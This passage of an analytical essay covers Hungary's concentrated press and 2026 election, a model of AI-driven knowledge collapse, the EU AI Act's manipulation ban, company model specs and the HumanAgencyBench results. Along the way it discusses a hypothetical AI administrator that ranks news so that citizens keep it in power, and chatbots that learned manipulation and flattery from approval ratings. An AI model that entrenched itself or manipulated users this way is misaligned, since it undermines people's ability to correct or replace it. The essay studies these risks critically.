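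Spokesmen for Orbán's government, however, said that left-liberal outlets had dominated the press before 2010 and that conservative investors had brought balance. They described the closure of Népszabadság as a private owner's business decision, and pointed out that anyone could still read or watch outlets that criticised the government. Critical outlets did survive, but a wish for balance among private owners doesn't explain why state companies spent public money on advertising so differently from other advertisers.

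### What voters saw before the 2026 election

In the parliamentary election of 12 April 2026, Orbán's main challenger was Péter Magyar, a former Fidesz insider who led a new party, Tisza. Observers from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe measured how television news covered the campaign. ODIHR's *Statement of Preliminary Findings and Conclusions* (2026) gives these shares of airtime:

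| Channel | Government | Fidesz | Tisza |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 (public) | 43% | 22% | 29% |
| TV2 (private) | 51% | 21% | 26% |
| Hír TV (part of KESMA) | 20% | 60% | 18% |

All three channels covered the government and Fidesz mostly in a neutral or positive tone and Tisza mostly in a negative one. Viewers therefore heard a lot about the alternative, but mainly from its opponents, which is what Mill warned against. There were almost no debates where they could hear both sides together.

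The institutions that should have enforced balance also did little to help viewers. According to ODIHR, the media regulator failed to act on biased coverage during the campaign. The election commission's highest fine for such coverage was less than 2 million forints (about €5,200), and a court then reduced it to a sixth of that amount.

Two other private channels, RTL and ATV, were broadly balanced, and most of the news sites the observers monitored were neutral or critical towards all sides. People could get a fuller picture, but only by consulting several outlets. The students in the Beijing experiment had a similar option and mostly did not use it.

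### The government lost

Tisza won 53.2% of the vote and 141 of the 199 seats, while Fidesz won 38.6% and 52 seats, according to Political Capital's *Hungarian Citizen Election Report* (2026), a joint project of six Hungarian organisations. Turnout was a record 79.6%, and Orbán conceded within hours.

Voters removed Hungary's government in a landslide even though pro-government outlets made up more than 80% of the country's traditional media, by Political Capital's estimate. A concentrated press therefore does not make a change of government impossible. Observers had also found an uneven playing field in 2022, according to The Brussels Times' *Election observers sent to Hungary amid polarised political environment*. Fidesz won that election in a landslide, with 54% of the vote, so the press was heavily skewed both when the party won and when it lost.

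One reason is that the remaining independent outlets could still uncover failures and publicize them. In February 2024 the news site 444 reported that Hungary's president had pardoned a man convicted of helping to cover up child abuse. She resigned within days. Magyar then denounced the system in an interview on Partizán, a YouTube channel, and became a national figure almost immediately. A small outlet was enough to expose the pardon because others could repeat the story and officials couldn't plausibly deny it.

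Voters also noticed some failures without journalists' help, such as what food cost and how long they had waited for a doctor. Political Capital attributes the fall of Orbán's system largely to economic crises, which had weakened his majority until discontent could no longer be hidden. It says the system depended on continually demonstrating that most people supported it. This closely resembles Kuran's account, in which people stay quiet because they think they are outnumbered.

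Tisza gave them evidence that they were not. Magyar visited more than 700 towns and villages, and the party had over 2,500 local groups, according to *Breaking the Spell* (2026), by a network of pro-democracy campaigners. Fidesz politicians posted on social media twice as often, but Tisza's candidates reached two to three times as many people. Independent polls had also shown Tisza ahead, and The Brussels Times' *Elections in Hungary fall again short of international standards say election observers* notes that the result matched the polls. Someone in a village full of Fidesz posters could learn from a rally or a poll that most of the country disagreed with Fidesz.

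A weaker claim is still defensible, that a concentrated press delays change and makes it harder. Fidesz won four elections in a row, and its opponents needed a defector, an enormous ground campaign and an economic crisis to beat it. But Fidesz's many sincere supporters, a divided opposition, favourable electoral rules and the state's resources also contributed to those victories. Nobody can rerun the elections of 2014, 2018 and 2022 with a freer press, so there is no good estimate of how much the concentrated press prolonged Orbán's time in power.

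The administrator's citizens would be in a worse position than Hungarian voters, because they have no counterpart to 444 or Partizán and no pollster that the administrator doesn't control. They would still notice if they couldn't see a doctor, but they could easily miss a rise in deaths from 2% to 3% of patients, because nobody sees enough patients to notice it without statistics.

### After the change of government

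A new government inherits its predecessor's means of control. In July 2026 Magyar's government told the state broadcasters to suspend all their news programmes (Lercher 2026, *«Schluss mit Propaganda»*). Heitzer (2026), in *Ungarn*, describes Magyar as using the tools of Orbán's system to dismantle it and driving Orbán's appointees from office, up to the president.

There is a case for switching off public news, since broadcasters that had campaigned for one party could hardly be trusted to report fairly on its successor. But a government that can do this to end propaganda could also do it to avoid criticism, and Hungarians need independent reporters to judge Magyar just as they did to judge Orbán. In *Hungary’s parliamentary elections*, the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly (PACE) welcomed the new government's first steps but warned against "replacing one majoritarian practice with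 another".

### When people stop adding to what everyone knows

Hungary's independent outlets survived partly because people visited their sites, saw their advertisements and gave them money. If readers get the same news from an AI system instead, the outlets can lose that support without any government acting against them. Websites that depend on volunteers face a similar risk, because someone who asks a chatbot how to fix a program doesn't post the question where others could learn from the answer.

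*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models this problem mathematically. In the model, good decisions need both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the particular case, such as one patient's symptoms. People learn mainly to help with their own case, but their effort also adds a little to the general knowledge everyone shares. Nobody is rewarded for that contribution, so people ignore it when they decide how much effort to put into learning.

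The stock of general knowledge, *X*, measures how precisely people understand the world. It changes from one period to the next according to

1/*X*′ = 1/(*X* + *K*) + Σ²,

where *X*′ is the next period's stock, *K* is what people add, and Σ² is how much the world changes in the meantime. Old knowledge becomes outdated, so people have to keep adding to the stock just to maintain it. Suppose Σ² is 0.1. A stock of 5 stays at 5 if people add 5 in every period. If they add only 2.5, it falls towards 3.9. If they add nothing, it falls to 3.3, then 2.5, then 2.

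How much people add to public knowledge depends on what they gain from learning. Suppose a doctor succeeds only if she is right about both the disease and the patient. Medical knowledge makes her right about the disease 90% of the time, and careful study would raise her chance of being right about the patient from 60% to 80%. Studying would therefore raise her chance of success by 0.9 × 20 = 18 percentage points. If an AI system already tells her so much that study would raise her chance of being right about the patient only from 95% to 97%, the gain is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 points, so she studies less.

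Her patients do better today because the AI's advice is good. But doctors who study less discover less that is useful to other doctors, so medical knowledge gets worse. If that knowledge were right only half the time, the original 20-point improvement would shrink to 10 points. Doctors would then have even less reason to study, and medical knowledge would get worse still.

Whether this spiral ends in collapse depends on how strongly people's effort responds to its rewards. In the model, the critical elasticity is 4, meaning that effort falls by about 4% when the reward for it falls by 1%. When the stock of knowledge is very small, halving it cuts the effort needed to maintain it to a quarter. With an elasticity of 2, actual effort falls only by half, so the stock recovers. With an elasticity of 6, effort falls to an eighth, and the stock keeps shrinking towards zero.

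When the elasticity is above 4, the outcome also depends on the accuracy of AI advice. Below a certain accuracy, a society that starts with enough general knowledge keeps most of it, while one that starts with too little loses all of it. Above that accuracy, every society ends up with no general knowledge. The AI still gives excellent advice about each particular case, but under the model's assumptions that advice is worthless without general knowledge.

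People are therefore best off when AI is accurate but stays below the level of accuracy that causes collapse. In very large communities, the best accuracy approaches 1/*α* of that level, where *α* describes how quickly effort becomes burdensome. An elasticity above 4 corresponds to an *α* below 1.25, so the best accuracy is more than 80% of the level that causes collapse. A regulator who overestimated the best accuracy by a quarter, and let AI reach that estimate, would cause the collapse.

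Acemoglu and colleagues propose that regulators permanently limit the accuracy of personalised AI advice by adding noise. If the stock of knowledge has run too low, regulators would first suspend the advice until people have rebuilt that knowledge. A government seems unlikely to tell doctors to use deliberately worse advice about their patients. It could more easily act on the researchers' other finding, that helping people pool what they learn increases general knowledge and makes collapse less likely.

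### How far to trust the model

*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) argues that the model divides knowledge too rigidly, assumes that AI can't produce general knowledge, depends on an elasticity that nobody has measured, resembles many earlier alarms about new technology, and leads to a remedy that no government could carry out.

Of these, the missing measurement weakens the prediction of collapse most, because with an elasticity of 3 the same equations predict a lower stock of knowledge but no trap. At any elasticity, though, the model still predicts that more accurate personal advice reduces general knowledge in the long run and, beyond some point, leaves people worse off.

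The assumption about AI is already wrong in some fields, such as mathematics, where AI systems now prove new theorems and software can check the proofs. Acemoglu and colleagues extend their model so that AI adds its own general knowledge. The stock of knowledge then never falls to zero, but people still contribute less as AI advice improves. If AI added enough, it could more than make up for what people no longer contribute.

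Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model's cohorts are identical and replace one another without overlapping. In reality, older people teach younger ones, partly because they care what happens to them. A retired nurse who trains students without pay would slow the decline. But she could teach only what she knew, and someone would still have to notice when that knowledge went out of date.

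The model also doesn't cover politics, though the hospital example suggests a connection. A patient privately advised to avoid a dangerous hospital may never complain about it in public. The advice protects her, but without her complaint, other people miss a warning and the administrator faces less criticism.

### Fewer visits and fewer contributions

The best evidence that AI reduces contributions comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. R. Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that activity fell by about 25% in the six months after ChatGPT's release, relative to similar sites in Russia and China, where few people could use ChatGPT, and to mathematics forums, where it was less useful at the time. Experienced users cut back about as much as beginners did, and the quality of posts hardly changed, so the lost posts were not just easy or repeated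 questions.

People also read and edited Wikipedia less after ChatGPT's release, particularly on subjects where ChatGPT was a good substitute, according to research that Acemoglu and colleagues cite. In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation reported that human visits to Wikipedia had recently been about 8% lower than a year earlier, and blamed AI answers and social media. Because editors and donors start out as visitors, fewer visits may eventually mean fewer of both, though a visitor who leaves would not necessarily have become an editor.

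News sites and other publishers are at risk if readers stop at the AI answer. The Pew Research Center studied the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to Google pages with an AI summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source in the summary in only 1% of visits to pages that had one. The summaries may not have caused the whole difference, because Google tends to show them for questions that a short answer can settle. The study also doesn't measure how much income news sites lost.

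None of this shows that people know less than before. A programmer who gets a correct answer in ten seconds is better off, and Stack Overflow's archive is still there. The loss would appear later, when someone has a new problem that nobody has discussed in public. John Wihbey raised a related concern with Hendrix, that AI models learn from the past while much of what matters in a democracy is new and not yet predictable. Many AI systems now search the web before they answer, but this helps them keep up only if someone has published the new information.

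Yang, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *AI Epistemic Risks*, place this loss among several others. The paper's 30 authors include many of the researchers whose persuasion experiments found that chatbots can spread false beliefs as well as correct them. They identify three ways in which AI could damage a society's ability to form accurate beliefs:

- It can persuade and manipulate people, on someone's instructions or by accident.
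- People can hand over so much of their thinking to it that their own abilities decline.
- People and AI systems can learn from each other's output until both draw on a narrower range of ideas.

They think AI is already making ideas more alike. They also expect the three mechanisms to reinforce one another, which seems plausible because people who have stopped comparing sources are easier to mislead and less likely to write anything that would broaden what AI systems learn. But the evidence for each mechanism is much stronger than the evidence for how they combine, because hardly any experiments have studied more than one at a time.

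### Independent sources make mistakes too

A society that simply trusted its independent press would sometimes be wrong, because newspapers miss important stories, repeat false ones and follow each other's lead. Owners and advertisers can capture newspapers, just as governments can, and Magyar Nemzet's owner was a private businessman. Even Hungary's independent outlets leaned slightly towards the opposition, according to Political Capital.

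Independent sources can be useful even if none of them is reliable. Suppose each of three newspapers has a 30% chance of missing a scandal at a hospital. If they investigate separately, the chance that all three miss it is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. If all three reprint the same agency's report, it is 30%. Real newspapers fall in between, because their reporters read each other's work and share assumptions. Three separate newspapers also produce more false alarms than one, so people need ways to check their reports.

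The same reasoning applies to AI systems that combine what many people know. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate model to show that replacing specialised local systems with a single global one worsens people's learning on at least one subject. Local systems that learned from nearby or topic-specific data improved learning. The model's networks are idealised, but the result suggests that a country would do better with several AI systems that draw on different sources than with one that most people regard as the best.

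AI can also make dissent easier. A reporter new to a subject can use it to search years of archives, as Wihbey pointed out. A citizen without a lawyer can ask it to explain a public contract, and a small party can produce videos that once needed a studio. Both sides in Hungary had these tools, and the richer side didn't win. ODIHR observed AI-generated disinformation and videos that stoked fear of an opposition victory. *Breaking the Spell* reports that Orbán's AI campaign failed to persuade voters and that Magyar used some of it to mock him.

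AI may also help people deliberate. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) makes the case for this, but warns that a system could produce agreement by persuading people instead of helping them reason with each other. It recommends that people check what the AI writes, that the AI offer several options instead of one, and that its use be voluntary. These precautions would help if organisers wanted a real debate, but would do less against an administrator that preferred agreement and ran the debate itself.

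AI is most useful for checking claims when the evidence is already available. It can compare a minister's claim with a published budget in seconds. It helps much less when nobody has recorded the evidence or the authorities won't release it. Hungary's independent journalists told the observers that they persistently had trouble getting information from the government. Someone in the hospital still has to count the deaths and be willing to tell a reporter, and the reporter needs a publisher that can afford to print the story.

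## Rules that protect judgement as well as options

Independent hospital figures help citizens only if nobody has distorted how citizens weigh them. Legislators and AI companies have begun to write rules that limit how an AI system may influence people's decisions. The most detailed is Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act, which bans harmful manipulation and deception. It has applied since February 2025 and is one of nine bans listed in the European Commission's overview, *AI Act*.

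### The European ban, condition by condition

The ban covers companies that supply AI systems and organisations that use them. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* set out the conditions that must all be met for the ban to apply.

The ban applies only if the system uses a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique. The original proposal covered only subliminal techniques, and the European Parliament pressed for the other two, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. Despite the word "purposefully", nobody has to intend the manipulation. The guidelines also cover a system that learned to manipulate because manipulation earned it better ratings, as chatbots did when researchers trained them on simulated users' approval. One technique on the list is misdirection, which means drawing attention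 to some things so that people miss others. A news summary that puts a government failure in ninth place might be an example.

The technique must also materially distort behaviour, so that people take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. Authorities only have to prove that the technique is likely to do this, usually to an average member of the group. They still need a baseline, but it is easier to estimate one for a single decision than for the whole course of Bob's preferences.

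The distortion must work by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision. The Commission says this requires knowing the available options, the risks and benefits of each, and how the AI system may affect one's behaviour. It includes effects on opinions and beliefs. It also notes that under European consumer law, even accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts a decision. A system could therefore leave every option open, give only accurate information and still meet this condition.

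Finally, the decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to the person who makes it or to others. The harm may be physical, psychological, financial or economic. Authorities should consider how long it lasts, how many people it affects and whether it accumulates, but the effects on individuals must be material in each case. The ban does not cover manipulation without such harm, and one of the Commission's examples is a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking.

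The ban also does not cover lawful persuasion, which the Commission describes as open about its aims, accurate, and respectful of people's ability to judge for themselves. Consent can matter too. For example, a language course may use subliminal techniques if learners know about them and freely agree.

### Slow influence without a victim

Suppose 52% of voters would replace the administrator if its news summaries had no effect on them. Over ten years, pleasant and accurate summaries persuade some of these voters to keep it, and support for replacement falls to 47%. The administrator stays, although 95% of voters vote as they would have without the summaries. Those who changed their minds are healthy, have lost no money and enjoy the summaries.

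An authority could argue that the ranking of the news was misdirection, and that citizens who didn't know how it affected them could not make an informed decision. Significant harm would be much harder to show. A society has lost a chance to change course, but the Commission mentions broader societal harms mainly as something that can compound harm to individuals.

The case would be stronger if the hospitals were failing, because patients' deaths are physical harm to other people. But the authority would have to show that the ranking of news affected votes, and that those votes led to deaths, using figures that the administrator controls. The ban would therefore be easiest to apply after someone had exposed the failure that the influence was hiding.

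Dropping the harm condition would extend the ban to a lot of trivial or helpful influence. It would be better to add a separate rule for systems that supply much of a population's news, with a limit on the total shift in opinion like the bounds Kanwal and Tran proposed.

### Who enforces the ban

The Commission's guidelines, published on 4 February 2025, are not binding (Pingen, 2025, *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*). They leave enforcement of the ban mainly to national authorities and let anyone with grounds to suspect a violation complain. A company can face a fine of €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But each country decides whether to fine its own public authorities, so an administrator that governed a country might face no fine.

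In August 2026 the Commission also gained powers over general-purpose models, the kind behind most chatbots. It can evaluate them, restrict access to them, and fine their makers up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). McNeil (2026), in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, reported that the Commission will monitor risks including "harmful manipulation", can interview companies' staff, and has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers. The Commission could use these powers to learn how a company trained a model, which a user complaining about one conversation could hardly discover.

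More recent legislation has focused on other problems. The newest ban under Article 5, which took effect on 2 December 2026, covers sexual deepfakes and child abuse material (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). In November the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which would cover addictive design (Benton, *EU plans crackdown on unfair online practices*, 2026). The Act might limit some influence that people enjoy, but it deals with commercial practices and so might not apply to a public administrator.

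### What AI companies ask of their models

AI companies' own rules have no harm threshold. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which the company published in January 2026 and uses in training, asks Claude to change people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument. Claude should also offer balanced perspectives where relevant, be wary of promoting its own views, and encourage independent thinking. One of Anthropic's reasons, which applies directly to slow influence, is that Claude talks to so many people that nudging them towards its views could affect society far more than one person doing the same.

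The constitution accepts that people will rely on Claude as they rely on a doctor or an encyclopedia, provided that Claude is reliable and their trust depends on that reliability. It also offers a test for manipulation. If Claude would be uncomfortable telling someone how it is influencing them, or expects them to be upset if they found out, something is probably wrong. The test would catch a chatbot that lied about a failed booking. It works less well when the influence has changed what people object to, since the administrator's contented citizens might not mind learning exactly how it had ranked their news.

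The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a similar document, forbade the assistant from steering users in pursuit of its own agenda, including by concealing relevant facts or by selectively emphasising or omitting viewpoints. This rule comes closer to covering the news summary than Anthropic's test does. But a model can influence people without an agenda, as GPT-4o did when training made it flatter them, and the Model Spec covered flattery in a separate rule.

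Checking for selective emphasis requires many replies. An auditor could ask a model the same question a thousand times, worded as people with different opinions would word it, and count how often it leaves out each argument. A company could measure the effect on users with a randomised comparison, like the one that would test Bob's feed. If opinions on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25, two groups of 10,000 people would be enough to detect a one-point shift, which no user would notice. Outsiders could run this comparison only if the company cooperated or the law required it to.

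Edelman and colleagues criticise writing values as plain text because models must then interpret vague principles, and companies must patch those principles when they fail in new situations. "Balanced", for example, could mean equal space for each side or space in proportion to the evidence. Their criticism is fair, but outsiders can at least test a published rule.

### Testing 25 models for support of human agency

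In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) built tests of six behaviours they think support human agency, meaning people's capacity to shape their own future deliberately. For each behaviour, a language model wrote 3,000 messages from imaginary users, and the researchers kept 500 good and varied ones. Another model scored the tested models' replies, starting from 10 points and taking some off for specified faults.

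| Behaviour | What the imaginary user does | Average score of 25 models |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding value manipulation | Wants to follow an unusual value at some cost, such as a preference for palindromes | 42.1% |
| Correcting misinformation | Sends a dense paragraph with one false statement | 39.6% |
| Leaving important decisions to the user | Asks the model to make a major life decision and promises to act on it | 39.2% |
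| Encouraging learning | Asks for guidance on a problem without the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintaining social boundaries | Proposes that the model become, say, a romantic partner | 33.0% |
| Asking clarifying questions | Leaves out crucial information | 24.2% |

No company's models did well at everything. Anthropic's scored highest overall but lowest on avoiding value manipulation, at 25.1%, compared with 56.2% for Meta's. Newer models weren't always better. Versions of Claude 3.5 scored about 90% on social boundaries, whereas Claude 4 models scored between 12% and 24%. But several of the newest models scored between 62% and 81% on asking clarifying questions, which many older models hardly ever did.

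A low score on value manipulation does not prove that a model manipulates people. If someone wants to turn down a well-paid job because the company's name isn't a palindrome, a good friend might mention the pay, and a model that did the same might lose marks. Sturgeon and colleagues chose odd values to keep moral and political disputes out of the test, but this also makes the result less informative about the values people care about most.

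A group of 468 people also judged 900 of the replies. The marking model's agreement with the average human score was 0.58, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Individual people's agreement with the average of the others was only 0.32. The automatic marking therefore seems usable, but people evidently disagree a great deal about what supports agency.

The models date from 2025 or earlier, and companies have since released newer ones. Each test is a single exchange and does not measure what a real person went on to believe or do. The administrator could pass all six parts and still bury its failures in the daily summary. Sturgeon and colleagues warn developers against training models to maximise the scores.

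### What a mandate could add

An option-preservation mandate could include safeguards for the later steps between an option's existence and its use.

| Safeguard | Step it protects | What it could require of the administrator |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of influence | Believing that the option would work | Publish how the summaries rank news and how far they move opinion |
| Exposure to alternatives | Knowing of the option and thinking of it | Carry a page that rivals write themselves |
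| Periodic fresh choices | Acting on a wish for change | Leave office unless citizens choose it again |
| Independent sources and auditors | Believing that the option would work, and learning what others want | Give outsiders the hospital records, and let them run opinion polls |
| Rival advisers | Forming beliefs and wishes | Let citizens consult AI systems under different control |
| Time to deliberate | Forming wishes and learning what others want | Make no irreversible changes while citizens are still debating them |

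Disclosure lets citizens discount an interested party's forecasts of chaos. It is most useful when it includes measured effects, such as a three-point fall in support for replacement, because few people will read a technical account of a ranking system. But disclosure alone can't be enough, since the Commission recognises that people may be unable to resist influence even when they know about it.

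Exposure to alternatives has to come with a reason to look at them, as it did when students in Beijing were given temporary encouragement. Asking people to choose again works better after they have tried the alternative, which is the idea behind delayed choice screens. The effect of asking again also depends on how the rules treat people who do nothing. Suppose 30% of adults would vote to keep the administrator, 25% would vote to replace it and 45% would stay at home. The administrator stays if replacing it requires the votes of half of all adults, but goes if keeping it requires them. If the larger number of votes wins, the administrator stays by 30 to 25, and absence doesn't count as support for either side.

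Auditors protect citizens' beliefs only if the administrator doesn't choose the auditors, pay them or decide which records they see. Several auditors are safer than one, just as three separate newspapers are safer than one.

Rival advisers might help even if none of them is trustworthy. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) studies a person who consults several AI systems whose aims all differ from hers. Competition between them can serve her about as well as a perfectly aligned adviser would, provided that her values are close to some weighted average of theirs. Suppose she cares equally about good hospitals and low taxes. If one adviser cares only about hospitals and another only about taxes, the average of the two matches her values.

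Now suppose both advisers also want the administrator to stay in power, which doesn't matter to the citizen. Every weighted average of their aims then includes that wish, so the condition fails, and adding more advisers with the same bias doesn't help. Citizens therefore need many advisers, with different interests in whether the administrator stays in power. People also have limited time, and an adviser may gain more by pleasing those who already agree with it than by informing everyone else.

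### Deliberation apart from competition

In 2021 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a more ambitious way to protect how people form their wishes. He wanted to separate deliberation, in which people work out what they want and settle disagreements, from competition, such as making money, campaigning and fighting wars. Competition pushes people to adopt whatever views spread or win, and to delegate to whichever AI is available first. Pausing competition would require a very broad truce. Christiano suggested that aligned AI systems could instead compete on people's behalf and keep them safe, while people took their time deciding how to use what the systems had gained.

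He acknowledged that persuasion doesn't fit neatly into either category. People need to hear each other's arguments to think well, but everyone who argues has a motive to be selective. Communities could deliberate separately for a time or agree not to manipulate each other, though he expected any solution to be messy.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about these questions, doubted that deliberation would go well without competition. He argued that modern standards of argument spread largely because societies that held them conquered others, or because societies adopted them to avoid being conquered. Without such pressure, he thought, the standards might drift as clothing fashions do. He also wondered what would motivate people to argue well once they no longer needed to impress allies and employers.

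Dai guessed that poor deliberation could easily reduce the future's potential value by more than half, while Christiano guessed about 20%. Neither had evidence that could settle the matter. Christiano agreed that competition is a useful check on bad ideas, but he was inclined to restrict some kinds of binding commitment because people might use AI to lock in a view before they had a chance to abandon it.

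That restriction is easier to defend than the full proposal because it protects later deliberation whether Dai or Christiano is right about how well people will deliberate. Free time alone is not enough. The administrator's citizens may have security and leisure, but if one system supplies everything they read, they will mostly spend any extra time to think on that system's account of the world.

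### Objections to protecting judgement

Adults are entitled to let someone else decide. *HumanAgencyBench* penalises a model for making a life decision for a stressed user who asked it to, but many adults would resent an assistant that refused. The safeguards above allow people to defer and make it possible for them to stop, just as a patient who follows her doctor's advice can still consult another doctor. Deference in voting also affects other people, because a citizen who lets the administrator decide her vote helps keep it in power over neighbours who never agreed to defer.

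Another objection is that someone has to decide what counts as good information. Edelman and colleagues point out that we can't define "full information" from people's preferences alone. Rules can avoid much of this problem by regulating access instead of truth. For example, any group that collected signatures from 1% of adults could write its own page in the summary, and auditors could receive the original death records.

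Citizens chosen by lot for short terms could check the signatures and appoint the auditors, with their decisions open to appeal. They would make mistakes, but they would have less reason to favour the administrator than officials it had appointed would. Hungary's media regulator, for example, whose council members Fidesz had nominated, did little about biased coverage.

The hardest objection to answer is that ordering a system to promote deliberation also allows it to shape minds. Suppose designers reward the administrator for the share of citizens who can give three arguments on each side of a public question. It chooses the arguments, teaches them in schools, and raises the share from 20% to 80%. Deliberation has improved by this measure, but citizens have learned from a single source which arguments are worth knowing. The administrator could also propose postponing the vote until people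 had deliberated properly.

### A duty not to interfere or a duty to improve

This objection is a good reason not to give such a system a general duty to improve people's judgement. A duty not to interfere gives it less scope, since it only forbids making people's judgement worse. But a system that supplies the news can't avoid influencing people, because it has to rank some stories below others. A duty not to interfere would also leave earlier damage in place. If it had applied to Chen and Yang, they might have had to leave the Beijing students with the beliefs they had formed under censorship.

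The two duties can go to different parties. The system would have a duty not to interfere and a few specific tasks that outsiders can check, such as answering questions about itself accurately, publishing its measured influence and carrying its rivals' pages unedited. Schools, newspapers and citizens' groups would be responsible for improving judgement, since they can disagree with one another and people can ignore any one of them. They would need money that the administrator couldn't withhold. Otherwise it could cut off its critics' funding, as Hungary's government did by withholding advertising.

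A drawback of this division is that an AI system might teach people to reason better than schools do. People could still choose an AI tutor, preferably one that the administrator doesn't control. Where nobody looks for a second source any more, someone other than the administrator could pay people to try one for a few months, then stop paying and see what they keep reading.
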